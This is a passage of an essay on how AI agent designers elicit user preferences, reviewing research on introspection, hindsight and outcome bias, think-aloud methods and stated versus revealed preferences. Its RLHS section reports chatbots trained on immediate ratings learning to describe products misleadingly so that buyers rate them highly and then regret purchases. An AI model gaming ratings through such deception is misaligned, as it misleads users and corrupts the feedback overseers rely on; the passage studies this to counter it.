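All these results are compatible with Ericsson and Simon's view, because the researchers asked for explanations, which Ericsson and Simon also expect to change people's thinking. The argument therefore applies to questions like "why?" but not to plain thinking aloud. Wilson and colleagues offer some support for this distinction, citing studies in which people who concentrated on their feelings without trying to explain them did not show the same disruption.

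Mega and Volz (2014), in *Thinking about thinking*, are less willing to exempt thinking aloud. They draw on work by Schooler and others, who hold that putting any nonverbal experience into words can distort it. In their main example, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then wrote a detailed description of the robber were worse at picking him out from photographs. But writing a detailed description from memory is much more demanding than saying "one stop, fine", so the example is stronger evidence against questions such as "describe exactly how the layover made you feel" than against thinking aloud.

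The separate, popular claim that people choose better after a few minutes of distraction than after deliberating has replicated poorly. In an early experiment, 60% of people chose the best of four cars after a distraction and 25% after deliberating. Newell and Shanks report that many researchers, themselves included, could not repeat the result, and that in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whatever they did beforehand. This counts against any general rule that thinking harms choices, but it does not test the jam or poster results, because the people who deliberated did not have to write down reasons. The jam and poster experiments had 49 and 43 participants, and larger repeats of them would be more informative than further debate about whether distraction helps.

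### What reaches the specification

The order of the interview largely determines whether a shifted preference gets into the specification. If the traveller chooses a flight before explaining why, the explanation can't alter that choice, and a designer who writes down only the choice keeps the original preference. Writing down the explanation as well may introduce a shifted preference, and giving the explanation may influence the traveller's next choice in the same session.

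That influence could be considerable. At the end of the poster experiment, the students picked a poster to take home, with nobody watching. In the control group, 20 of the 21 students (95%) chose a painting, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had given reasons (64%). If the groups were alike beforehand, writing reasons changed the kind of poster that about 31 in every 100 people took, though with so few students the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 54. An agent that learned from the students who gave reasons would choose cat posters more often than one that learned from the control group.

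A quick check at the end of the session would not reveal the problem. The students' choices matched their ratings about equally well in both groups, because those who had given reasons acted on their new preferences. Similarly, a designer who writes a specification after an interview and tests it on the traveller ten minutes later may get a high match rate that doesn't last. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments of their own in which the attitudes people expressed after giving reasons poorly predicted what they did later.

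More interviews may not help either. In another study that Wilson and colleagues mention, people who gave reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who gave them once.

### Satisfaction a few weeks later

The poster experiment also measured satisfaction after the students had taken their posters home. Another experimenter reached 40 of the 43 students by telephone, for most of them an average of 25 days later. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and whether they planned to keep it. She also asked how much they liked it and what price they would sell it for.

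Students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, by about 0.7 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 1.4), based on the published test statistic. If satisfaction follows a normal curve, a randomly chosen student from the control group would be happier with her poster than a randomly chosen student who had given reasons about 70% of the time. The interval is wide, so the effect may be much smaller.

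On the day of the experiment, students who gave reasons rated the poster they went on to choose at 8.4 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.9 in the control group. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons faded from memory over the following weeks and the students went back to their usual way of looking at pictures.

If that is right, the students who regret their choice should be those who took a humorous poster because of the reasons they gave. The six of them who could be reached were the least satisfied, with an average standard score of −0.45. But the 14 who gave reasons and still took a painting averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the 19 in the control group who took one. If those 14 had been as satisfied as the control group, the overall gap would have been less than half as big. Choosing the wrong kind of poster therefore seems to explain only part of the dissatisfaction. Some students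 may have switched from one painting to the other, and some who wrote down what was wrong with the Monet may have kept noticing it. These subgroups are small, and the students sorted themselves into them, so the experiment can't establish why the students were dissatisfied.

A specification is more like the poster than a single flight is, because the agent keeps using it after the traveller has forgotten the interview. But nobody in the experiment used the students' reasons to make further decisions for them. Unlike the students, who could not exchange their posters, an agent's user can also correct the agent after the first bad booking.

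### People who know the subject well

Giving reasons should do less harm to people whose reasons all support the same preference. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well more often have such consistent reasons. They cite an earlier study in which giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot.

They looked for the same pattern with posters by dividing 35 of the students by number of art courses taken. Among those with fewer courses, giving reasons lowered the average rating of the paintings from 7.39 to 5.56. Among those with more, the average was 6.25 without reasons and 6.50 with them. Giving reasons also lowered later satisfaction, from 0.21 to −0.54 in the less experienced group and from 0.14 to −0.02 in the other.

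The statistical support is weaker than these averages suggest. The direct test of whether experience changed the effect of giving reasons on satisfaction was not significant (p = 0.14). Wilson and colleagues do report a significant result from comparing the inexperienced students who gave reasons with everyone else. This shows that those students were less satisfied, but it doesn't establish that experience protected the others. Experience made no detectable difference to which posters people chose.

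Knowledge doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which 13 professional stockbrokers said how much weight they gave each factor when choosing shares. Those weights correlated at only 0.34 with the weights researchers worked out from their actual choices. The brokers may have known more than the question allowed them to express, since people can easily confuse how much a factor matters in the market with how much they use it.

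Experts do better when they only have to recognise their own way of deciding. In a study by Harries and colleagues, which Newell and Shanks also review, doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts, one of which showed how far their own decisions had depended on facts such as age and cholesterol. When they picked the three charts that seemed closest, their own was among them 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

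Careful interviews can work too. Ikomi and Guion asked 19 flight instructors in structured interviews to state their rules for judging. For 12 of them, the stated rules predicted their judgements better than weights inferred from their past judgements did. That is close to an even split, but it means that explanations from experienced people can compete with a statistical model.

Wilson and colleagues give can openers as an example of something people can explain their preferences about without much risk. Flights probably fall between can openers and paintings. Price and layover are real reasons and easy to state. A frequent flyer who says "I never connect through an airport with only one late flight out" has probably learned this from a bad experience. Somebody booking their first long trip is more likely to come up with a reason on the spot.

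### Three interview questions, rewritten

Instead of asking a traveller why they chose a flight, the interviewer could show them a few more pairs of flights and ask which they would take. Suppose the flight with a 14-hour layover always costs £400, while the price of the one with a two-hour layover rises from pair to pair. If the traveller still takes the short layover at £600 but switches at £700, then avoiding an hour of waiting is worth between about £17 and £25 to them. An answer such as "I hate waiting" would not give that range. However, this method misses reasons specific to one trip, such as a friend cooking dinner in Bangkok, and anything the pairs leave out, such as air miles. The traveller's few choices in a test may also depend on the order of the options, so the interviewer should vary it.

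The question "What should the agent have done differently, and why?" could be replaced with "Which of these flights would you have been happy for it to book?", followed by a list of the flights that were available at the time. The traveller would then judge specific options without having to invent a rule. The answer won't show whether the agent misunderstood the request, ignored an instruction or should have asked a question first. It also can't reveal a remedy that isn't on the list, such as flying a day later. The traveller still knows how the booking turned out, which could affect the answer.

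**"What matters most to you when you book a flight?"** has no "why" in it, but it still asks the traveller to explain their choices in general. As with the doctors, recognising a description may be easier than producing one. After the traveller has made a dozen choices, the interviewer could show three short descriptions, such as "pays up to £20 to save an hour" and "takes the cheapest flight with one stop", and ask, "Which of these is most like you?" At least one description should be wrong, because people may agree with whatever they see. But the traveller can only recognise patterns that somebody has thought of. They may never mention that they refuse to fly with a particular airline, or that their employer limits fares.

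An interviewer may still want to ask "why?", because it is often the quickest way to find out about such limits. It is safest to ask at the end, after the traveller has made all the choices that will go into the specification. The designer can then treat the answer as a suggestion to test on later bookings.

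## How knowing the outcome changes a critique

A traveller who reads the log of an agent's booking and says "It should never have picked that" usually already knows how the trip went. The same person might have judged the choice differently on the day of the booking. The later critique can be a better or worse guide for the agent than the earlier one would have been, depending on why they differ.

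### Four reasons people say something different later

Suppose another traveller, who doesn't mind the wait itself, sees the 14-hour layover and accepts it to save £120, expecting to sleep in the terminal. Before the trip, a researcher asks the traveller how likely they are to get no sleep there, and they say 30%. They get no sleep. A week later, the researcher asks them to criticise the booking and to recall the probability they gave. The numbers in this example are invented.

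The traveller may have forgotten. People seem to forget early steps first, at least in some tasks. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, students who described their mental addition afterwards, with only their answers in view, made 82% fewer statements about the first steps than students who talked while adding, but only 30% fewer about the last steps. Choices between gambles showed a similar pattern, but anagrams and visual puzzles did not. A traveller might therefore remember deciding against the £520 flight but not how they interpreted the words "1 stop".

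Hindsight bias would push their memory towards what happened. One way to measure it is the hindsight shift:

hindsight shift = probability recalled after the outcome − probability given before it

If the traveller now recalls having said 55%, the shift is 55 − 30 = +25 percentage points. One person's shift could just be poor memory, so the researcher also needs travellers who slept well. Suppose 20 travellers gave an average estimate of 30% beforehand. The ten who got no sleep recall an average of 48%, a shift of +18 points, and the ten who slept recall 24%, a shift of −6. If memories had only become vaguer, both groups should have shifted in the same direction. The 24-point difference between their shifts is associated with the outcome.

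Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result. The traveller may remember the 30% risk of a sleepless night and still call the booking a bad decision. If they would pay £200 to avoid such a night, the risk amounts to an expected loss of £60, half of what they saved. The booking was therefore a good decision, even though it turned out badly. An agent that learned from the complaint would start avoiding risks that this traveller should want it to take.

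Finally, the traveller may have learned something, perhaps that the terminal closes its seating area at midnight. If they now put the chance of a sleepless night there at 90%, they are right to change their mind, as long as they don't claim to have known it all along. "Check whether the terminal stays open overnight" is a useful rule that an interview before the trip would probably have missed. The night may also have given them a new preference, such as a willingness to pay for a hotel.

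### Evidence for hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments. In the first, students read about a little-known event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome. Each of the other four groups read that a different one of the four had happened.

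| Outcome | Average probability, no outcome given | Average probability, told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students who believed an outcome had happened rated it 15 to 23 points more likely, even though at most one group could have read the true outcome. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant. Knowing about the sleepless night could similarly make "1 stop" in an agent's log look like a warning rather than a routine detail.

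These figures alone don't prove an error, because a student who reads that the Gurkhas won has some reason to think they were stronger than the account suggested. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked students who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, students who knew the outcome overestimated what other people had known, which is closer to what someone does when criticising an agent.

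None of these experiments measured a hindsight shift as defined above, because they compared different people. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked the same students to recall their predictions. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had taken place.

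The original experiments have a mixed replication record, with two failures and one success listed in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public database of replications. Seda and colleagues (2025) reported one of the failures and concluded that the experiment had low replicability. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people. That experiment is more relevant here because participants were asked to set the outcome aside, as a designer might ask a user to do. Other studies also support the general effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 of them and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, so a designer shouldn't assume that every confident complaint after a bad trip is hindsight.

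### Good decisions that turn out badly

Baron and Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in five experiments in which undergraduates judged other people's decisions (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in some versions of the case and killed the man in others.

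The doctor's decision was the same in both versions. On the figures given, the patient would live another 13.8 years on average with the operation (0.92 × 15), compared with ten without it. Students nevertheless rated decisions more highly when they turned out well. In other experiments, they rated the decision-maker as more competent after a good outcome, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. When asked, they said that outcomes shouldn't affect such judgements. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found outcome bias again.

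In Baron and Hershey's cases about money, students also judged a choice more favourably when the rejected gamble turned out badly. Similarly, a traveller who hears that the £520 flight left nine hours late may praise the agent for booking the £400 one, even though the agent did not know there would be a delay.

Outcomes are a reasonable guide to competence when people don't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey removed this reason for judging by outcomes by making clear to students that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Users of an agent rarely have all the information the agent had. If a booking goes wrong and the traveller can't tell whether the agent checked the connection, the bad result is some evidence that it didn't. A log of what the agent looked up would let the traveller see whether it checked, without having to infer this from the result.

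Bad outcomes can dominate a small study even when they are rare. Suppose an agent takes a sensible risk that goes wrong one time in ten. In ten sessions with ten different users, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The user who experiences the failure will probably have the most to say, and the designer may write a rule to prevent it. The problem is worse when researchers give users only failures to read. Goyal and colleagues' participants read only about bad camera sales, so we can't tell from their criticism of the agent's tactics what they would have thought of the same tactics after a good sale.

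### How people remember a session

Satisfaction after a task depends partly on which moments people remember. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold a hand in cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose the longer one, although it involved more discomfort overall.

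Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a related pattern in 154 patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later judgements of the whole procedure followed the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, and the length of the procedure made very little difference.

According to the peak–end rule, the usual summary, people remember an experience as close to the average of its most intense moment and its last. Suppose a traveller's annoyance with an agent over four minutes is 2, 2, 7 and 6 out of 10. The remembered annoyance would be (7 + 6) / 2 = 6.5. If the agent then spends another minute showing a clear but slightly tedious summary, with annoyance at 3, the total annoyance rises from 17 to 20, but the remembered annoyance falls to (7 + 3) / 2 = 5. The traveller would therefore rate the longer version better in a questionnaire at the end of the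 session.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wants to predict. The students used their memory of the cold water to decide what to repeat, so remembered annoyance may be a good predictor of whether the traveller will use the agent again, though it is a poor measure of how much annoyance the agent caused and when. Pain is also very different from shopping for flights. Travellers will probably care more about the ticket than about how the search felt, and a single rating of both can't separate them.

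### Reporting during a task or after it

The experiments on hindsight and memory suggest collecting reports as early as possible, which favours concurrent think-aloud, but direct comparisons with retrospective think-aloud favour it less clearly. In *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols* (2003), van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens had 40 students do seven searches in a university library's online catalogue. Half thought aloud as they worked. The other half worked in silence, then watched a video of their session and commented on it. The researchers counted the problems they found and noted whether each one showed in what the student did, what the student said, or both.

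| Average per student | Thinking aloud during the task | Commenting on the video afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Problems seen only in behaviour | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Problems heard only in comments | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Problems both seen and heard | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| All problems | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Searches completed correctly, out of 7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The totals are almost identical, but the mix of problems differs. Students who thought aloud mostly described difficulties that the researchers could already see. Those who watched the video each added four or five problems that hadn't shown in their behaviour. Van den Haak and colleagues suggest that the video group had more time to comment, even on things that hadn't held them up. That could make the video method better for finding out what people want, since preferences often don't show in behaviour. But some of these comments may be new opinions rather than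 memories of the search.

Students who thought aloud also completed 0.7 fewer searches, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.3, so the true effect could be very small. The difference is larger than the near-zero average that Fox and colleagues found across many experiments, and the searches were hard enough that students completed only about 40% of them. The experiment also had no group that worked in silence and reported nothing. Expecting to report later can change performance too. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, students who knew they would report afterwards mostly gained or lost accuracy on the same tasks as those who talked while working. The gap between 2.6 and 3.3 therefore compares two kinds of reporting, and neither figure shows how students would do without reporting.

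There was no independent record of what the students in either group had attended to. Guan, Lee, Cuddihy and Ramey (2006) collected such a record for their own participants in *The Validity of the Stimulated Retrospective Think-Aloud Method*, which Hyrskykari and colleagues cite in defence of replays. They tracked people's eyes during simple and complex tasks, then had them comment on a recording. People described objects in the order they had looked at them, and rarely mentioned things they hadn't looked at. Their accounts of complex tasks were no less accurate.

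According to a later article, *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking*, people failed to mention 47% of the things they had looked at. They may have forgotten these or not thought them worth mentioning. The gaps matter most where people struggled, because their comments became sparse and general there. A designer would most like to know what the traveller was thinking while comparing two confusing fares, but the traveller watching a replay may say only "I was just looking at the options".

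Asking directly about a gap helps a little. The later article describes an experiment in which people saw 20 homepages for seven seconds each and then said whether they had noticed particular parts. They had looked for an average of 510 milliseconds at the parts they said they had definitely noticed, and 200 milliseconds at those they said they hadn't. So "I never saw the layover" is some evidence, but the traveller may still have looked at it. The traveller's answer may also be less reliable than those in the experiment, because someone who has had a bad night has a reason to defend their choice, and the participants had none.

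Even a very short delay can make people say less about how they reached a choice. In *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had Chinese students fill gaps in English texts. Nine thought aloud, and ten explained each choice immediately after making it. The second group mostly said that their answer was right or sounded familiar, much like a traveller saying "it was obviously the best one", and said less about how they had reached it. This comparison of the two groups is an illustration based on one easy gap.

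### When later feedback is the better guide

People who rate an agent's work before they know how it turned out avoid hindsight bias, but they can still badly misjudge the work, and the agent itself may be the cause.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. It argues that an immediate rating depends on the person's prediction of how things will go, and that a chatbot can make this prediction more favourable without improving the result. Suppose an agent describes a 14-hour layover as "a convenient connection", and the traveller comes to believe the flight has a 90% chance of suiting them when the real chance is 20%. If a suitable flight is worth +1 to them and an unsuitable one −1, they expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 but will on average get 0.2 −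 0.8 = −0.6. Training on their immediate rating therefore rewards the false description. Waiting to collect the rating until they have seen the true layover removes that reward, because the description doesn't change the length of the layover.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) shows the rater a simulated result before asking for feedback. The main tests used shopping chatbots. Another AI model played the customer, decided what to buy, simulated what happened next and judged which of two conversations had been better. One chatbot learned from judgements made straight after the conversation, and another from judgements made after the simulated result.

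The researchers then had 200 people use the finished chatbots, 100 per chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask the chatbot about features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

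| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A designer who had only the first ratings would have seen no real difference between the chatbots and might have picked the one that led people to buy the wrong television.

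This is strong evidence against relying on immediate satisfaction, but it doesn't show that every late critique is fair. The chatbot had access to the true features throughout, so customers who marked it down later were blaming it for something it should have told them, not for bad luck. The sleepless traveller, by contrast, is blaming the agent for a 30% risk that they accepted. Training can cope with some bad luck because lucky and unlucky results average out over thousands of simulated purchases to roughly the expected value of the decision, whereas a single user's critique is based on only one result.

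The feedback in training also came from an AI model. The human study tested what that training produced, not whether people's own late critiques would make a good specification. Participants shopped to an assigned requirement, so the results provide little evidence about how people discover what they want. All the main measures concern one purchase, so the study has no match rate for later choices.

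### Tracing an objection back to a decision

Researchers can also use late feedback to find an earlier moment when the agent should have asked the user. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test called FeedbackTrace from 100 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In each session, the user eventually objected to something, for example by rejecting an approach or reporting a failure. The researchers traced each objection back to the decision that caused it and wrote down what the agent should have checked with the user. In one illustration, an agent's clean-up step risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

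To limit their reliance on the objection itself, the researchers left out cases that depended on essential information unavailable before the user objected, and required each description to be based on one or two pieces of evidence from the earlier record. These rules still allowed evidence that appeared between the decision and the objection, so some hindsight could remain. The researchers then gave eight AI models the record up to but not including the objection and asked them to find the decision. Even with a tool that organised the evidence, the best model scored 0.52 out of 1 for describing the same decision.

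The low score could mean that the models are poor at spotting risky decisions, or that the decisions stood out only to people who knew about the objection. The two reviewers who checked the answers agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions, but both had read the objection. Fischhoff's results suggest that knowing about it would make the decisive evidence look more obvious than it was, and the reviewers may have agreed because they shared the same hindsight. A third reviewer who hadn't seen the objection would be a fairer comparison for the models.

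The method still gives designers a clear advantage over asking users for general rules. Users can turn "You shouldn't have booked that" into "Before paying, the agent should have asked about the 14-hour layover", and the designer can check the log to see whether the agent had the information it needed to ask.

The wording of the question matters when a reviewer can see the whole record. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI models score each action in finished household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. When asked whether the action had helped, one model scored actions that achieved part of the goal 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than actions that changed nothing. The gap was only 0.05 when the model was asked whether the task would succeed, because the full record shows whether it did, and that answer is the same for every action.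 People may not behave like these models, but asking a traveller whether each step helped, instead of whether the booking worked out, takes no extra effort.

### Hiding the outcome from half the reviewers

In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff says his early contribution was to find tasks that separated hindsight bias from "the genuine learning that can come with knowing what happened". A designer can make a similar separation with an agent's log.

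Take the log of the £400 booking and divide a group of reviewers at random. Half read the request, the flights available, what the agent looked up and what it booked. The other half read the same log and also learn that the traveller got no sleep. Both halves answer the same questions:

1. Given what the agent could have known, how good was this decision?
2. How likely was it that the traveller would get no sleep?
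3. What should the agent do on similar trips?

For the second question, reviewers who know the outcome should answer as if they didn't. If they give higher probabilities than the reviewers who don't know it, they are showing hindsight bias. If the two groups give similar probabilities but the informed reviewers think the decision was worse, outcome bias is the likely reason. Forgetting doesn't affect the answers, because all the reviewers have the log in front of them.

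Differences in the third answer could come from either bias or learning. The designer can find out which by running agents with each set of rules on new trips and measuring the match rate and the travellers' satisfaction. If the informed reviewers' rules do better, the reviewers learned something useful from the outcome. If their rules do worse, perhaps because the agent now pays hundreds of pounds to avoid a small risk, the reviewers overreacted to one bad night.

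A third group helps explain the difference. These reviewers learn that the terminal closes its seating area at midnight, but not how the traveller's night went. If they propose the same rules as the informed group, knowing about the closure was enough to prompt those rules. If they propose the same rules as the group told neither fact, the informed reviewers were probably reacting to the traveller's bad luck.

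The test needs more people than most interview studies have. Suppose 30% of reviewers object to the booking when they don't know the outcome, and 50% object when they do. The designer would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The test also relies on outsiders, who may care less about sleep or money than the traveller does.

The traveller can't take part in the blind group, because they already know how the trip went, but they can criticise the booking twice, once just after the agent makes it and again when they get home. The first critique may influence the second, and the difference between them still reflects both bias and learning. But the designer will know which rules the traveller proposed only after the bad night, and can test those on other trips before the agent follows them.

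## The gap between what users say and what they choose

A traveller may say that price matters most but book a £520 flight over a cheaper one. An agent that followed the traveller's statement would have bought the cheaper ticket. What people say they want is a stated preference. Their choices, ratings and edits can show their enacted preferences, which economists call revealed preferences.

Some disagreement between the two is just noise, because people don't always make the same choice twice. A larger gap can have several causes.

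| Cause | What might have happened to the traveller | What should close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Poor self-knowledge | They think price decides their choices, but long waits put them off more | Showing them their past choices |
| Mismatched measures | By "price" they meant the whole trip, including an airport hotel, and the analyst compared only fares | Measuring the same thing both times |
| Changing context | They were talking about holidays, and this trip is for a job interview | Asking about this trip |
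| Wish to look good | Being thrifty sounds better than being impatient | Letting them answer in private |
| Weak self-control | They had settled on the cheap flight, but a "two seats left" banner rattled them | Letting them choose in advance, without the banner |

When users choose something other than what they said they wanted, they are wrong about themselves only if the cause is poor self-knowledge. If the cause is weak self-control, the agent may do better to follow what they said than what they chose. A study that finds a gap therefore doesn't show a designer how to respond unless it also narrows down the cause.

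### Which emails people want help with

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) wanted to know when an AI system should offer to draft a reply. They asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company. GPT-5 wrote 16 descriptions of incoming requests, one for each combination of four factors: urgent or not, high or low effort, important or less important sender, and routine or novel. In one urgent, low-effort case, a director needs an updated slide for a call that starts in an hour. In a high-effort case that isn't urgent, the chief legal officer wants a transition plan by the end of next month.

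Each participant saw 15 random pairs of emails, chose the email in each pair that they would rather have AI draft, and gave a reason, for a total of 750 comparisons. At the end, participants ranked the four factors by importance.

The researchers used the choices to estimate how much people wanted help with each email. The correlation between this estimate and effort was 0.597, compared with 0.244 for an important sender, 0.244 for a routine request and zero for urgency. Eight of the 16 emails were high-effort and eight were low-effort, so there are 64 possible pairs of a high-effort and a low-effort email. A correlation of 0.597 means that people wanted more help with the high-effort email in 54 of those pairs. When urgent emails are paired with non-urgent ones in the same way, people wanted more help with the urgent email in 32 of the 64 pairs.

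Yet participants gave urgency the best average rank (2.06), followed by effort (2.18). They mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they gave while choosing, and 66% of participants mentioned it afterwards, when asked an open question about what they had considered. Lai and colleagues then tested three simple rules for predicting the choices, each with fixed weights for the four factors.

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Choices predicted |
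|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the survey rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| From the choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The paper describes the result as a "complete preference inversion" and advises designers to learn from users' behaviour instead of asking them. It suggests that urgent emails come to mind easily because they are stressful, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

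### Was it a complete inversion?

The survey order only partly reversed the order from people's choices. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.3, whereas a complete reversal would give −1 and put effort last. In the survey, effort came a close second to urgency. Their averages would have been equal if three of the 50 participants who put urgency one place above effort had swapped them.

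Even the small lead for urgency may come from the order of items on the survey form. The published form lists urgency, effort, sender and type, and the survey weights fall in the same order. If every respondent saw that list, some may have favoured the top item because of its position, as shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study favoured the stockings on the right.

The survey question also differed from the task. During the task, people chose which email they would rather have AI draft, but the survey question was what makes an email "worth drafting". An urgent message from a director is worth answering even if the reply is one line that nobody needs help writing. Someone could therefore rank urgency first on the survey and still choose help with the long report, without being inconsistent.

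The rise from 20.3% to 66% is not strong evidence that people rewrite their reasons afterwards, because the first figure is a share of 750 comparisons and the second is a share of 50 people. If each person had a 20.3% chance of mentioning urgency in each of their 15 comparisons, independently each time, about 97% of them would have mentioned it at least once. People also gave more reasons in the later answer, where the form prompted them to list several factors. They gave an average of 2.82 reasons there and 1.03 per comparison. As a share of all the reasons given, urgency went from 20% to 23%.

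The zero correlation for urgency is uncertain because it comes from only 16 emails, giving a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to +0.5. An average of zero could also hide opposite effects. Some people may want help when they are short of time, while others may not want to check a machine's work close to a deadline. People wanted help with urgent routine emails more than with urgent novel ones, which hints at such opposite effects, but the interaction was not statistically significant.

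The accuracy figures are also weaker evidence against asking users what they want than they seem. The gap between 57.7% and 61.3% is 27 choices out of 750, or about half a choice per person. The survey rule gave urgency a third more weight than effort, though their average ranks were nearly the same and proportional weights would have been about 29% for urgency and 28% for effort. Lai and colleagues also applied one set of weights to everybody, so the experiment doesn't show how well each person's own ranking predicts their choices. The rule based on choices had an advantage because its weights came from the same 750 choices it was predicting.

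The choices were also hypothetical. Participants pretended to have someone else's job and said which imaginary email they would want help with. Nobody received a draft, had to check one or missed a real deadline. The study therefore compares two kinds of statement more than it compares statements with behavior.

People wanted help with laborious emails, but some badly underrated how much the effort mattered. Participants who were uncomfortable with AI all ranked urgency first and gave effort an average rank of 3.25. Those who were comfortable with AI ranked urgency and effort about equally (2.08 and 2.05). Designers could reasonably start by offering help with long, complicated replies, and should be wary of a settings page that asks users to rank abstract factors. They could avoid that problem by asking users which of two emails they want help with.

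### Abstract priorities and concrete requests

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, had much more data and paid closer attention to how the measures matched. They reanalysed PRISM, a public collection of ratings that people around the world gave to chatbot answers in late 2023. Participants first rated how important it was for an AI model to be factual, safe, creative, fluent and helpful, to present different viewpoints and to reflect their values. They then held about six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four chatbots answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 rated answers.

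The researchers designed a text feature to stand for each quality. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words. For safety, they counted phrases of caution. They then asked whether people who cared more about a quality also gave its text feature more weight in their ratings:

weight on the feature = average weight + γ × stated priority

Here γ is the number of extra rating points the feature earns for each standard deviation increase in the person's stated priority. If people reward what they say they value, and the feature measures it, γ should be clearly positive. Its average across the seven qualities was 0.09 (standard error 0.08), which is indistinguishable from zero. Length, which was not in the survey, was much more strongly associated with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points more.

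The text features were poor measures of what readers noticed, so they are weak evidence that people don't know what they value. Longer answers seemed more factual to participants, but answers with more numbers and capitalised words hardly did. Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, using participants' own ratings of how factual, safe and so on their chosen answers were. They averaged these ratings for each of the 21 chatbots across half the participants and tested the averages on the other half. With this measure, γ averaged 0.93. People who cared about safety gave higher ratings to chatbots that other participants had found safe, though they did not reward cautious phrases. When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average fell to −0.06.

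Suppose a traveller says that comfort matters most but ignores legroom when choosing a flight. If they keep choosing airlines that other passengers call comfortable, their statement was right and legroom was the wrong measure of comfort. An analyst who looks only at legroom may wrongly conclude that the traveller doesn't care about comfort.

The higher figure has its own weaknesses. It describes chatbots instead of individual answers, and an average over many raters contains less noise than a count of words. Chatbots that seemed factual also tended to seem helpful, creative and strong on the other qualities, with an average correlation of 0.92 between qualities. When the researchers removed this general impression of quality, γ fell to 0.29 (standard error 0.08), which is still clearly positive. The mismatch between measures probably explains a good part of the lack of a link between words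 and ratings, but this analysis doesn't show how much.

The choice of measure matters outside chatbots too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared how important people said various features were to them with the importance inferred from their decisions. The size of this gap differed between people with stable answers and people with unstable ones when the researchers compared scores (p = 0.05), but not when they compared ranks.

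Concrete requests predicted people's ratings better than abstract priorities did. Participants could comment after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues searched the comments for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The estimate implies that someone who had asked for shorter answers every time would give length about 3.5 points less weight than someone who had never mentioned it. Since the average weight was 5.56, even someone who always asked for shorter answers would probably rate longer ones a little higher. This may be because the answers were already short, at a median of 57 words.

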